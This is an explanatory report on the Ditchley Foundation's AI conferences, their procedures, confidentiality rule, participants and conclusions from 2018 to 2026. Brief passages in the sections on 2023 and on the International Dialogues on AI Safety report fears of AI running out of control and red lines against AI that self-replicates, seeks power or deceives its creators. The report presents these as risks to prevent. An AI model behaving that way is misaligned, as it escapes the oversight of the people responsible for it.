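# The Ditchley Foundation's conferences on artificial intelligence, governance and geopolitics

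## How a Ditchley conference is run and how to read its published note

The Ditchley Foundation is a British charity that brings politicians, officials, company executives, researchers and journalists together for private discussions of public policy, most of them at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. The foundation has worked steadily on artificial intelligence for about a decade, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), which announced principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles III called in September 2026. Outsiders learn about the foundation's discussions mainly from summaries it writes itself. To judge what a summary can prove, readers need to know who runs the foundation, what happens at a conference, and what participants promise to keep to themselves.

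### The foundation

Sir David Wills, a philanthropist who owned the Ditchley estate, set up the foundation in 1958. Companies House's *Company Overview for DITCHLEY FOUNDATION(THE) (00599389)* gives its date of incorporation as 24 February. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Our History*, Wills wanted to support the alliance between the United States and Europe. Diplomat Magazine reports that he was motivated by the belief that a lack of transatlantic cooperation before the war had allowed Hitler to rise. The foundation now describes its aim more broadly, as renewing democratic societies and their alliances.

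The Ditchley Foundation has two sister bodies in North America, an American one dating from 1964 and a Canadian one from 1981. According to the Foundation's *Our Governance*, both recruit participants from their own countries, pay for travel and help to shape the programme. A German board, Ditchley Deutschland, followed in June 2023.

The foundation's members, called governors, elect a Council of Management, whose members are the charity's trustees. In practice, the chair invites candidates, generally from among the governors, on the advice of the existing trustees, so the trustees have a large say in who joins them. Dame Karen Pierce, a former British ambassador to Washington, became chair on 1 January 2026 (Ditchley Foundation, 2025).

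The council also appoints the director, who runs the foundation from day to day. James Arroyo has held the post since September 2016, according to the Ditchley Foundation's chronology of events, which fits the departure of Sir John Holmes that August in its *Former Directors*. Arroyo came from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, where he had been director for Europe and then director for data, according to the foundation's *James Arroyo OBE*. He was still director in December 2026. The published summaries give the director's impressions, so all those from this period give Arroyo's.

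A separate Programme Committee advises on subjects and suggests chairs and guests. Its members include Owen Larter, who leads frontier policy at Google DeepMind, and Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, alongside academics, diplomats, a civil servant and a Labour MP. People from the AI industry therefore have some influence over who discusses it at Ditchley.

Most of the money comes from the Wills family. In the year to March 2023, the foundation took in £1.59 million and spent £3.62 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DITCHLEY FOUNDATION*, and it was drawing on its investments faster than it could sustain. A legacy from Catherine Wills, the founder's daughter, then raised income to £76.71 million in the year to March 2024. Spending reached £4.64 million the following year. The only government money in the commission's five-year table is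 a grant of about £60,000 in the year to March 2021.

The Ditchley Foundation received £1.05 million in donations in 2023–24, less than a quarter of that year's spending, so it could evidently survive losing any one corporate donor. *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* lists donors including Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the MacArthur Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. The list is alphabetical and omits amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much Microsoft contributed.

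### One conference from invitation to summary

The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) includes the full timetable for its conference on AI and national security, held from 27 February to 1 March 2025. The timetable is a good guide to procedure.

Attendance is by invitation only, and a conference usually has about 40 participants, according to the American Ditchley Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation's *Privacy Notice* describes the people it approaches as having "a publicly identified interest in the given subject". Participants come "in their personal capacities, not as spokespeople for any country or institution", and receive board and lodging but no fee.

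The foundation sets the questions before participants arrive. The Ditchley Foundation's terms of reference for the 2025 conference (2025) run to six pages and already favour particular answers. They start from the view that democracies need their own AI capabilities and secure supply chains, and they promote an idea from an earlier Ditchley meeting of investors, a transatlantic network that would pool data and the specialised chips that train AI models.

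The first afternoon began in the library with a briefing on the state of AI. Two plenary sessions followed, one on threats and opportunities and the other on building resilient capabilities. In all three, the director introduced the speakers, who made opening remarks, and participants then raised their nameplates to join in. The day ended with drinks and dinner.

On the second morning the participants divided into three working groups, on AI capabilities and infrastructure, on defence and arms control, and on the resilience of society. Each group met twice, for two and a half hours in total. After lunch everyone returned to the library, where each group's chair and its rapporteur, the person who follows the discussion and reports its main points to the meeting, had about half an hour to report and take comments from the group's members.

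The conference as a whole also had a rapporteur, whose task was to reflect on the entire event, point out where participants had not agreed, and highlight any conclusions or recommendations. Participants could then make brief final remarks. The timetable allowed 35 minutes for both, and this was the only scheduled time when participants could correct an account of the whole conference. The director then had five minutes to close.

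Half an hour later, a panel held an hour-long Zoom briefing for an invited audience from what the foundation calls the wider Ditchley community, presenting the main findings and taking questions. These briefings reach more people than the conferences. The foundation says more than 600 people attended them in 2023–24, a year with ten conferences. The guests had a black-tie dinner before leaving on the Saturday morning.

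The written summary comes last, and the programme includes no stage for participants to see or approve it. The foundation does not regard the text as its main product, and writes in the same annual report that "Ditchley is about people not reports". In a conversation published by SayIt (2022), an archive of transcripts, a staff member said that Ditchley does not concentrate on writing policy papers and wants participants to take the discussion back into their own work.

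### The Ditchley Rule

The Ditchley Rule makes all contributions "unattributable". Under the 2025 programme, participants may afterwards use the substance of what they heard, but must not "under any circumstances" reveal to anyone outside the discussion "who it was that said it". The rule also covers exchanges outside the formal sessions, including those at dinner and on walks in the grounds, and it applies to any note the foundation writes later. The foundation does not record the discussions. The Ditchley Foundation's conference page for the same event (2025) gives a slightly stricter version, which bars participants from disclosing the speaker to anyone, including others who took part.

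Ditchley's rule is similar to that of Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use the information they receive, but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)". The main difference is that the Chatham House Rule also gives this protection to "any other participant". Chatham House's guidance, reproduced in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule AEA Annual Conference 2024* (2024), is that organisers should not circulate the list of participants outside the meeting.

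The Ditchley Rule has no such clause, and the foundation has published participants' names. Its *AI and creative destruction* (2023) summarizes a February 2023 conference on foundation models (large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses). The summary ends with a list of 41 people, each with a job or a short description, so readers can tell who attended but not who said what.

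The Ditchley wording protects the speaker's identity and does not mention affiliation. But the published list of 41 participants includes only one person from the AI company Anthropic and only one from DeepMind, so a phrase such as "a participant from Anthropic" would identify the speaker. Anyone who wants to keep the rule has to leave out the employer too.

The case for confidentiality is that people speak more freely. Chatham House's guidance says people relax when they need not worry about how being quoted publicly might affect their reputation. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *A Decade of Collaboration between SNF and Chatham House* adds that people can contribute as individuals rather than as official representatives. Both reasons are relevant to AI. At the 2023 conference, staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic sat with the British government's chief scientific adviser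 and a special adviser from the Cabinet Office. An official there might hesitate to criticise government policy on the record, and an executive might not want to give a rival or a regulator something to quote.

There is little evidence that the rule has this effect at Ditchley. The foundation's annual report includes praise from participants, but the foundation chose which testimonials to print. In one, Mary Flanagan, a Dartmouth professor, wrote of "diverse perspectives in a safe environment" after a 2024 conference on AI, work and education. According to the 2023 summary, people with a large stake in generative AI repeatedly raised the danger that it might "spin out of control". That sounds candid, but the text doesn't show whether they would have said less in public.

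The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the summary, and there is no recording to consult. A participant who thinks the director has misjudged the balance of opinion can say so, but cannot support the objection by naming the people who disagreed. The record is weaker still because participants speak in a personal capacity. If an executive at Ditchley supports compulsory safety disclosure, an idea raised in 2023, the remark does not commit the company. Confidentiality may well be worth these drawbacks to the people in the room, but it makes the published text weak evidence for everyone else.

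### Reading a Director's Note

The foundation calls its fuller summaries Director's Notes. The 2023 note on foundation models is useful for practice, and readers can compare it with an earlier note, *Technology, society and the state* (2020).

1. Find the disclaimer. In both notes it stands near the end, just before the participants' names. It presents the text as the director's personal impressions and adds: "No participant is in any way committed to its content or expression." Nobody can properly cite such a note as the position of Microsoft or of the British government, or as a joint statement by those present.

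2. Separate "some argued" from claims of general agreement. The 2023 recommendations stand under a heading that describes them as "not consensus but arising in the discussion". Among them is the view of some participants that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might be zero to three years away. Other scientists were "more sanguine". "Some" could mean two people or fifteen. Elsewhere the director makes a much stronger claim, that no one really expected a slowdown in AI development. This is still one person's reading of the room, and the 2025 timetable has no place for a vote that could confirm a reading of that kind. Many sentences have no speaker at all, such as the one that Britain cannot realistically start an AI race and expect to win. It is safest to treat those as the director's own.

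3. Check the list of names for missing groups. The 2023 note opens with the success of ChatGPT, yet nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, the company that made it. It also has a section on job losses, but the list contains no trade union official, whereas the 2020 conference had one from the Trades Union Congress. Broad agreement means less when the people with most reason to object were absent.

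4. Look for the note's own list of what the conference left out. In 2023 the director recorded that participants had not discussed security and geopolitics enough, and that they had raised AI's environmental footprint without considering it. Earlier in the same note there are several confident sentences about competition with China and dependence on foreign suppliers. Given the later admission, they deserve little weight.

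5. Compare the result with the terms of reference, if the foundation has published them. For the 2025 conference these asked whether AI needs an equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections, and one working group had arms control in its title. The published summary does not mention arms control. The group may have failed to agree, or agreed on something too sensitive to print, or the subject may simply have fallen out when someone shortened the text.

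The Ditchley Foundation's event page (2025) summarizes more than nine hours of formal sessions at the 2025 conference in one paragraph of about 170 words. It reports "near-unanimous agreement" that AI would be transformative, but has no disclaimer or list of participants, so readers cannot tell who agreed. The next conference in the series took place in February 2026, but in June the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) still consisted of the outline written before the event.

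## What the conferences on AI, democracy and work concluded, and who attended

AI was one of many subjects at the foundation's conference on technology, society and the state, held from 20 to 22 February 2020. Participants discussed how democracies could stay competitive and true to their values as technology changed faster, and their discussion ranged from health data to indoor farming. Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer and a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, chaired the conference. The 34 other participants on the foundation's list included Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, the Labour peer Lord Mandelson and a campaigner from Extinction Rebellion.

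The director, James Arroyo, recorded a remark that the discussion felt like a constitutional convention, with people setting the rules for a new world and hoping to protect their values better than earlier generations had. He added that democracies perhaps needed something like that. The difficulty would be finding delegates the public would accept, and the same difficulty applies to the thirty-five guests invited to the country house for the conference.

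Arroyo put the convention at the top of a list headed "Ideas, not consensus", a format he used again in 2023. The nine ideas vary greatly in scope. One is an agreed glossary, because people meant different things by words such as "privacy", and another is a national strategy for AI in education. The last is that climate change "is bigger than all of this". The list doesn't give a date for any of the ideas or name an organisation to carry them out.

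The sharpest disagreement was over national competition. Some participants argued that Britain needed a much stronger technology sector to be "a landlord not a tenant", and that without one it would be reduced to lobbying other countries. Others replied that competition between nations was a poor way to deal with health, inequality or the climate, and that common standards should come first. Participants agreed that governments cannot keep pace with technology and should not try, so they should write flexible rules that apply broadly.

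Two years later, in the terms of reference for its February 2022 conference, the Ditchley Foundation asked whether democracies needed their own model to counter Chinese "techno-authoritarianism". *Techno-Democracy* (2022), the foundation's list of themes from the briefing afterwards, includes a warning that authoritarian governments might handle technological change better. It also includes a tentative proposal for a digitally enforced "injunction", or pause, in a crisis, which large technology companies might impose across borders. A year later, participants discussed whether the technology companies themselves should slow down.

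### Foundation models, February 2023

Forty-one people met on 23 and 24 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's public release. The Ditchley Foundation's terms of reference had described a disagreement over whether foundation models were a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some experts thought they were. Others thought the models only imitated people, with a good sense of context, and a third group held that nobody understands human intelligence well enough to tell.

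The conference opened with demonstrations of a chat interface that answered general questions, calculated, and summarised in different styles, and of Clova, a Korean service that telephones elderly people to check on their welfare. Clova had records of its earlier calls, so it could ask, "Are you still suffering with your stomach pain, Mrs Kwan?" Many listeners found this uncanny. According to the Ditchley Foundation's note, someone described Korean society as accepting the service, but no figures support this, and the head of the AI lab at NAVER, the company behind Clova, attended the conference.

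The briefing also described the code of these models as "grown rather than written", which helps explain the anxiety in the rest of the note. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the training itself sets the vast number of values that determine its behavior, and nobody can trace in detail how those values lead to a particular answer. As a result, alignment, or getting a model to do what the person directing it intended, was "a deep and fundamental problem". It also means auditors can't inspect and debug a model as they would ordinary software, because some of its abilities surprise even its developers.

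Participants heard that performance would keep rising exponentially for the next two years. Models that did about as well as an average student in most exams would soon be outstanding, but would still make unexpected mistakes and defend them confidently. Because the models could also write code, people could connect them to older software and, in time, to robots. Participants disagreed about whether the models produced new knowledge or only recombined existing knowledge.

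Participants "repeatedly debated" the suggestion that AGI might be no more than three years away, and some scientists were less worried. Those who urged the group to take the risk seriously were concerned that developers might accidentally create AGI, or something near it, and that it would run out of control and damage the internet. They proposed that governments should control the laboratories doing the riskiest work. The note gives little detail on what this would involve. Elsewhere Arroyo put the private sector's share of the technology and investment at 99%, so a government wanting such a laboratory would have had to build one almost from nothing or take over an existing one.

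Some participants concluded that slowing the development and release of generative AI was the only responsible step, because nobody could yet regulate it effectively. The institutions that might enforce safety rules were blocked, weak, uninformed or not yet invented, and effective global regulators were increasingly absent. But no one really expected a slowdown, because private companies were developing the technology for the market and racing each other.

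Others were similarly pessimistic but favoured the opposite policy. They argued that if the technology was already out, it should be spread by giving every country, company and individual a personal open-source AI agent, which would give them some leverage. The objection was that openness might itself be the danger, in which case governments should reduce the number of developers and restrict access. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could still contain the technology. A slowdown makes sense only if they could, and in that case open-source agents for everyone are hard to defend. Arroyo didn't record an attempt to settle this question.

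One proposal on regulation was to make safety disclosure a legal duty. Participants thought a definitive, fixed law impossible, and favoured audits of the companies that provide the technology, of their models and of the applications built on them. They were divided over whether existing law could stretch to cover generative AI or was wholly inadequate. Liability is hard to settle, for example, because copyright law applies if a model only aggregates existing content, but if its output is a new product, the company might be liable for false statements in it.

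Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content "seemed weak" given how much of it was to come. Some participants supported the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for an AI regulator, while others were sceptical. The director listed the questions of whether "ethical AI" was a distracting fantasy and whether governments would do better to insist on ethical companies.

The Ditchley Foundation later wrote a one-paragraph summary, which is the version a casual visitor to its website will read. It keeps the "grown rather than written" line and the concern about disruption, but omits the AGI timescale, the argument for a slowdown, the government laboratories and the audits.

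### Who was in the room in 2023

The list groups people by country, with 16 under the United Kingdom, six under the UK and the United States jointly, five under the United States and four under Canada. Australia, Belgium, Japan, South Korea and South Africa have one each, as does a joint heading for Canada and the UK. The last four people, including a Cabinet Office official, have no country listed. At least 23 of the 41 were therefore listed under the UK, alone or jointly with another country.

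Several people had more than one occupation, so the table below groups each person by the job listed first in their entry.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, including students | 11 | Michael Wooldridge and Nigel Shadbolt, Oxford |
| Technology companies | 10 | Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon |
| Government and party politics | 6 | Angela McLean, government chief scientific adviser |
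| Investors | 5 | Ian Hogarth, Matt Clifford |
| Non-profit and international bodies | 4 | Partnership on AI, World Economic Forum |
| Journalists and commentators | 2 | Kenneth Cukier, *The Economist* |
| Others | 3 | A futurist, an education executive, a former government adviser |

The companies sent senior people. Jack Clark had co-founded Anthropic, Pushmeet Kohli ran DeepMind's work on AI for science, and Ren Ito was chief operating officer of Stability AI, known for its image generator. Cristian Canton directed research and engineering in Meta's responsible AI division. Microsoft sent two people, including Brill, who had chaired a conference in 2020.

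Several participants worked on AI safety or governance, including Canton and Cass Matthews of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, a smaller AI safety company that is included among the technology companies in the table. Nicolas Moës was responsible for European AI governance at the non-profit The Future Society, and Rebecca Finlay led the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies.

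All six people from government and party politics were British, so no American or European Union official was present who might have disagreed with Arroyo's claim that governments were "utterly unprepared". Nobody came from a Chinese organisation, although the note discusses China's language models and its rivalry with the West. OpenAI and the trade unions were also absent, as were organisations of writers and artists, although participants discussed paying people for the use of their work. The only person listed under an African country was a doctoral student at Oxford, and the note acknowledges that the conference did not address global equity.

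### Three items from the note, checked in December 2026

Most of the 2023 note consists of questions, but three items are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

The three-year limit on the AGI estimate passed in February 2026, and by the usual definition AGI had not arrived. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. Progress since then has been very fast. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% on the same index, and Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) put the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 94%. The less worried scientists were right about the date, but the people they disagreed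 with had said only that AGI *might* come that soon. Those people were closer to the truth about the direction of progress than most forecasters, who Todd found had expected too little.

Disclosure law has moved towards what some participants wanted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Britain, where the conference took place and most of the officials worked, has no such law. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on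 AI regulation* (December 2026) that the prime minister wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill.

This match is not evidence that the conference influenced anyone. No state legislator attended, and the note mentions AI legislation already in draft around the world, so the idea of regulating these companies was not unique to Ditchley.

The expectation of no slowdown has proved correct so far. Companies have continued to release stronger models, and some people are still calling for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development, but it had not become law by that November, according to a Reason article on the proposed ban. This was the easiest of the three expectations to get right. A quarter of those present worked for technology companies, so the forecast was partly about what their own employers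 would do.

### From models to jobs

The 2023 note lists themes for the foundation's programme up to 2025, including defence, news and information, and the future of work. Later conferences took up all three, so the 2023 meeting, or at least the director's reading of it, shaped what Ditchley discussed next. The conference on news, held in December 2025, was about how the news media could support democracy and use AI to their own benefit, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Role of the New Fourth Estate in Renewing Democracy* (2025).

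The Ditchley Foundation's January 2024 conference was about democracy. Its terms of reference, *Transforming democracy* (2023), assigned a working group to each of three roles of the state: protector and police officer, framer of the economy, and democratic institution. The third group was to ask how AI could make representation more complete and officials more accountable. The foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024) concludes that AI can help to improve and manage democracy but will not "fix" it, because strengthening institutions remains a job for people.

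The conference on work and education followed from 22 to 24 February 2024. The Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024) summarises it in full, with the usual disclaimer about personal impressions, but does not name the director. The tone is calmer than in 2023, with "more techno-optimism than techno-dystopianism". Participants thought the short term looked difficult and the long term better. They noted that a technology such as electricity can take 30 to 40 years to spread fully, although anyone with a browser can use a language model immediately.

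Their practical recommendations were mostly about gathering information. Participants wanted governments and others to collect evidence on how businesses, schools and the armed forces were responding to AI, give companies incentives to share data on its effects, and raise public awareness. The recommendations are sensible, if unexciting, and fit the participants' complaint that nobody was systematically collecting information on how jobs were changing.

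The working groups went further, mainly by asking questions. One asked whether the state might become the employer of last resort after mass layoffs, and whether social security would turn into a universal basic income. The summary cites the coal-mining communities, where unemployment lasted for generations, as a warning against assuming that displaced workers will find jobs in new industries. Participants suggested tax relief for investment in training, to match the relief on equipment, and a "data tax" to fund lifelong learning.

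Participants expected AI to raise educational attainment overall but thought it might widen the gap between the strongest and weakest pupils, since private schools could buy better tools than state schools. They also discussed how personal AI tutors could let all pupils reach the same standard by giving each as much time as they needed, whereas pupils usually get the same teaching time and learn different amounts.

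Some participants firmly believed that demand for human work would survive because people want other people to teach and care for them. But according to the summary, such assumptions might erode "even, in fact, by next week".

The guest list may partly explain why the 2024 conference was more hopeful than the 2023 one. Of the 33 people named, only Rajay Naik, an education executive who sits on Ditchley's Programme Committee, had attended the year before. Two serving ministers came, Baroness Barran from the Department for Education in London and Stephen Lecce, Ontario's education minister, along with officials, heads of training companies, and staff from Meta and HP. The people who had talked in 2023 about systems running out of control did not attend. Going by the job titles, no classroom teachers or further education college staff attended either, although the summary mentions teachers among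 those present and praises the colleges as more innovative than universities.

The summary also dates the British government's AI Safety Summit to October 2023, but it took place that November. The Ditchley Foundation's *Impact of AI on work and education* (2024), the short version on the website, says the conference agreed that AI would probably change economies fundamentally. In the long version, that is the writer's own opening remark, and the conference agreed on the urgent need to understand AI's effects better.

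The foundation's conference on AI and work, from 26 to 28 February 2026, was meant to draw lessons from national security, defence and science, where AI was already changing people's jobs, and apply them to the wider economy. In its outline, the foundation asked how to build teams of people and machines as AI moves "from narrow assistance to delegated agency", acting with less supervision. It also sought "no regret actions", steps worth taking however the technology develops. As of June, the foundation had published only this outline and no conclusions.

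The same year, Ditchley held a series on higher education with the Lumina Foundation, an American funder of education after secondary school. A Lumina vice-president had attended in 2024. The series began in January at Greentree in the United States. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026) on redesigning higher education describes students with spiralling debts, and computer science graduates going "into unemployment" after a generation of advice to learn coding. Students seem to have noticed the poor job prospects. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% that autumn, though this doesn't show how many graduates lacked work.

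*UK Higher Education and the coming decade of AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation's outline for a London discussion in March, includes one observation from Greentree, that universities should make hard choices while they still have "money in the bank and time to implement change".

Warnings about jobs had grown stronger by June. In 2023 participants had expected the early losses in lower-skilled work, such as the routine text and graphics that companies outsource to developing countries. In 2024 they heard that some employers were considering deep cuts in graduate recruitment. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and the Burning Platform* (2026), the outline for another London discussion, states as fact that entry-level jobs for graduates are already starting to "evaporate" because employers are thinking of saving money with AI. The claim may be correct, but a discussion outline is poor evidence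 for it, especially one that gives no figures and describes employers as still considering the change.

That discussion was meant to prepare for the summit at Ditchley Park from 4 to 6 November 2026 on how colleges and universities can develop the abilities people will need alongside very capable machines. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026), on learning to think, now labels the summit a past event and includes photographs, but its text is still the advance outline of what the summit "will discuss".

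## What the meetings on national security, China and middle powers concluded

Nobody from a Chinese organisation attended the February 2023 conference. Eight months later, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park and signed a joint statement on the dangers of AI. Since then, the foundation's conferences on AI and security have mostly been about how the United States and its allies can stay ahead of China, or at least avoid depending too heavily on anyone else.

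### The October 2023 dialogue with Chinese scientists

In its December 2026 announcement of the Dumfries House Principles, the Ditchley Foundation writes that it worked with Berkeley to convene a "pre-discussion" for the British government's November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It says the discussion included Chinese participants and leading AI researchers, but gives no date or title.

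This was almost certainly the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, places the dialogue at Ditchley Park in October 2023 and lists the foundation as a partner. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, dates the meeting to 18–20 October and calls the resulting text the "Ditchley Statement". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly puts the meeting at Bletchley Park.

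The foundation somewhat overstates its role by calling it "convening". Four scientists convened the dialogue: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. FAR AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, writes in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised and facilitated the event, with the Berkeley group and Ditchley as partners. The other organisations confirm that Ditchley was a partner and that the meeting took place at its house, but not that it led the work.

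Nineteen people signed the statement. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The others included Max Tegmark of MIT and Sana Khareghani, who had run the British government's Office for AI. None listed a current job in a national government or at a big Western AI company. The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, now lists a twentieth signatory, Conor McGurk, who co-founded the organisation that supports the dialogues.

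The signatories warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is firmer, with a word that means "will" where the English has "may". They made four main recommendations:

- Governments should require people to register the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies.
- Governments should monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers.
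- If a system crosses an agreed red line, its operators should have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models should first have to satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross these lines.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

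The signatories agreed on a structure but left the hardest part, defining the red lines and the level of capability, for later. The statement is still much better evidence of agreement than a Director's Note, because people signed it and outsiders can hold them to the wording.

On 1 November, the day after the statement came out, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the UK government (2023). They recognised that frontier AI carried risks and that governments needed to work together, but they did not agree to compulsory registration or shutdown. The timing does not show that the scientists influenced the ministers.

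The dialogue has continued without Ditchley as a named host or partner. The table is based on the account on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website.

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Whom they briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
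| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees, and research on verifying safety claims | Policymakers and other experts, with Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing, and red lines that an international body would help to verify | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

At the Beijing meeting, the scientists began to specify the red lines that the Ditchley statement had left undefined. People from industry also joined the series. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice.

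The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the series, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as references for policy, but he did not name a policy.

### AI and national security, February 2025

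The participants in the foundation's February 2025 conference came mainly from the United States and Europe. According to the Ditchley Foundation, they agreed almost unanimously that AI would be transformative, and thought it was developing faster than expected. They thought governments understood this intellectually but had not acted on it, and that the gap between what governments said and did about AI was growing. The director had made a similar criticism two years earlier, calling governments "utterly unprepared".

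Their main recommendation was that leaders should take part in realistic crisis exercises, to experience the scale of what was coming. This fits the diagnosis, since another report is unlikely to move leaders if they already accept the argument and still don't act. But the published summary includes no scenario, organiser or plan for what a government should do afterwards. The designers of any exercise also have to guess what AI will be able to do, and a dramatic guess can persuade ministers even if it is wrong.

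Participants, who were concerned with Western security, also discussed the danger that AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023, a group that included Chinese members, had expressed a similar fear about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

The agenda covered much more than the summary. In its terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation observed that AI-generated disinformation had affected the 2024 elections less than many had expected, with the possible exception of Romania, where the election was annulled. One explanation it offered was that people believe what suits their biases, so a crude cartoon may work as well as a realistic fake video. It was more concerned about "silent" development, in which a rival hides a new capability until using it.

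The foundation also asked whether American companies would keep sharing AI with allies, whether the pursuit of AGI should become a national or international project, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could survive a war in which they were beating human-controlled weapons. The working group on defence was to consider which "backchannels" and negotiations were needed. The summary does not answer any of these questions.

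### Digital sovereignty for middle powers

A year later, participants at a conference held from 18 to 21 March 2026 again discussed what allies can expect from American companies. The conference was about middle powers, meaning states with real influence but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. The Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as "the ability to act independently in an AI and cloud-based world". A country that has it can count on its digital services staying available, its sensitive data staying secure and private, and AI systems following its own laws and norms.

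By that definition, sovereignty does not require a country to own everything it uses. The foundation considers full ownership impossible anyway. Frontier AI needs more investment than a middle power can manage alone, and a country that cut itself off from foreign technology would seriously harm its growth and security.

Dependence on American suppliers also carries risks. Ahead of a second conference, in June, the Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026) listed the reach of American law, the concentration of corporate power and political volatility as worries, but concluded that most middle powers cannot meaningfully separate themselves from American cloud and AI companies. Chinese technology already runs through Western supply chains, so a middle power may rely on the United States for its AI while running it on equipment partly from China. AI can also now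 find security flaws automatically, which often favours attackers.

The foundation has put forward three ways of reducing the risk.

The outline mentions **hybrid arrangements** with hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, without explaining them. Presumably a state would keep control of its most sensitive data and services and buy the rest. The June participants were to test how well this works as AI acts more independently. This is worth testing because an AI agent needs access to many systems to be useful, and each connection makes it harder to keep the sensitive ones separate.

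Leverage means having something the larger powers need. The foundation gives no examples. The Netherlands is an obvious one, since the Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of machines for making the most advanced chips, but few middle powers have anything comparable.

**Pooling resources among allies.** In its 2025 terms of reference, the Ditchley Foundation proposed reserves of computing power alongside the transatlantic network for data and chips. It also noted the near-monopoly that the United States and China have on the capacity to train frontier models. A pool that includes the United States would give its allies more computing power but leave them dependent on Washington.

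The foundation has published very little about what the March participants concluded. The June outline says only that they examined competing ideas of digital sovereignty and turned them into the practical challenge of "retaining agency". That phrase restates the problem, but it suggests they gave up on strict independence and were looking for room to bargain.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper published a month before the March conference, argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, with which a country could influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Ditchley was therefore not alone in taking the problem seriously. Its claim that no effective international forum existed to discuss the whole subject, which it used to justify a new programme, is harder to assess.

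The foundation's science and technology group met on 14 April to discuss the direction of AI and its effects on economies and nation-states, according to the event page, *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026). The session included a conversation with Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who invests in AI. The foundation meant the session to inform future work, such as a project on scaling up British innovation, but the page gives no conclusions.

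### US–China competition, 2018 to 2026

The Ditchley Foundation was considering China and AI before ChatGPT was released. For a 2018 conference on China and the West, it asked how to avoid "AI nationalism, where both sides seek to dominate future technologies", and the arms race that might follow. It also asked how both sides could build institutions and rules that worked for everyone.

Chinese participants joined an online conference in May 2021. The Ditchley Foundation's *China Today and Tomorrow* (2021) describes it as a Ditchley conference of just under 100 people. *China Forum Holds Conference on ‘China Today and Tomorrow’* (2021), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes it as a closed-door event of the centre's own forum, held in cooperation with Ditchley and a Chinese academy, with more than 100 people. Technology was one of many subjects. The Ditchley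 Foundation had set out a possible future in which China made all the chips it needed and escaped most outside limits on its growth.

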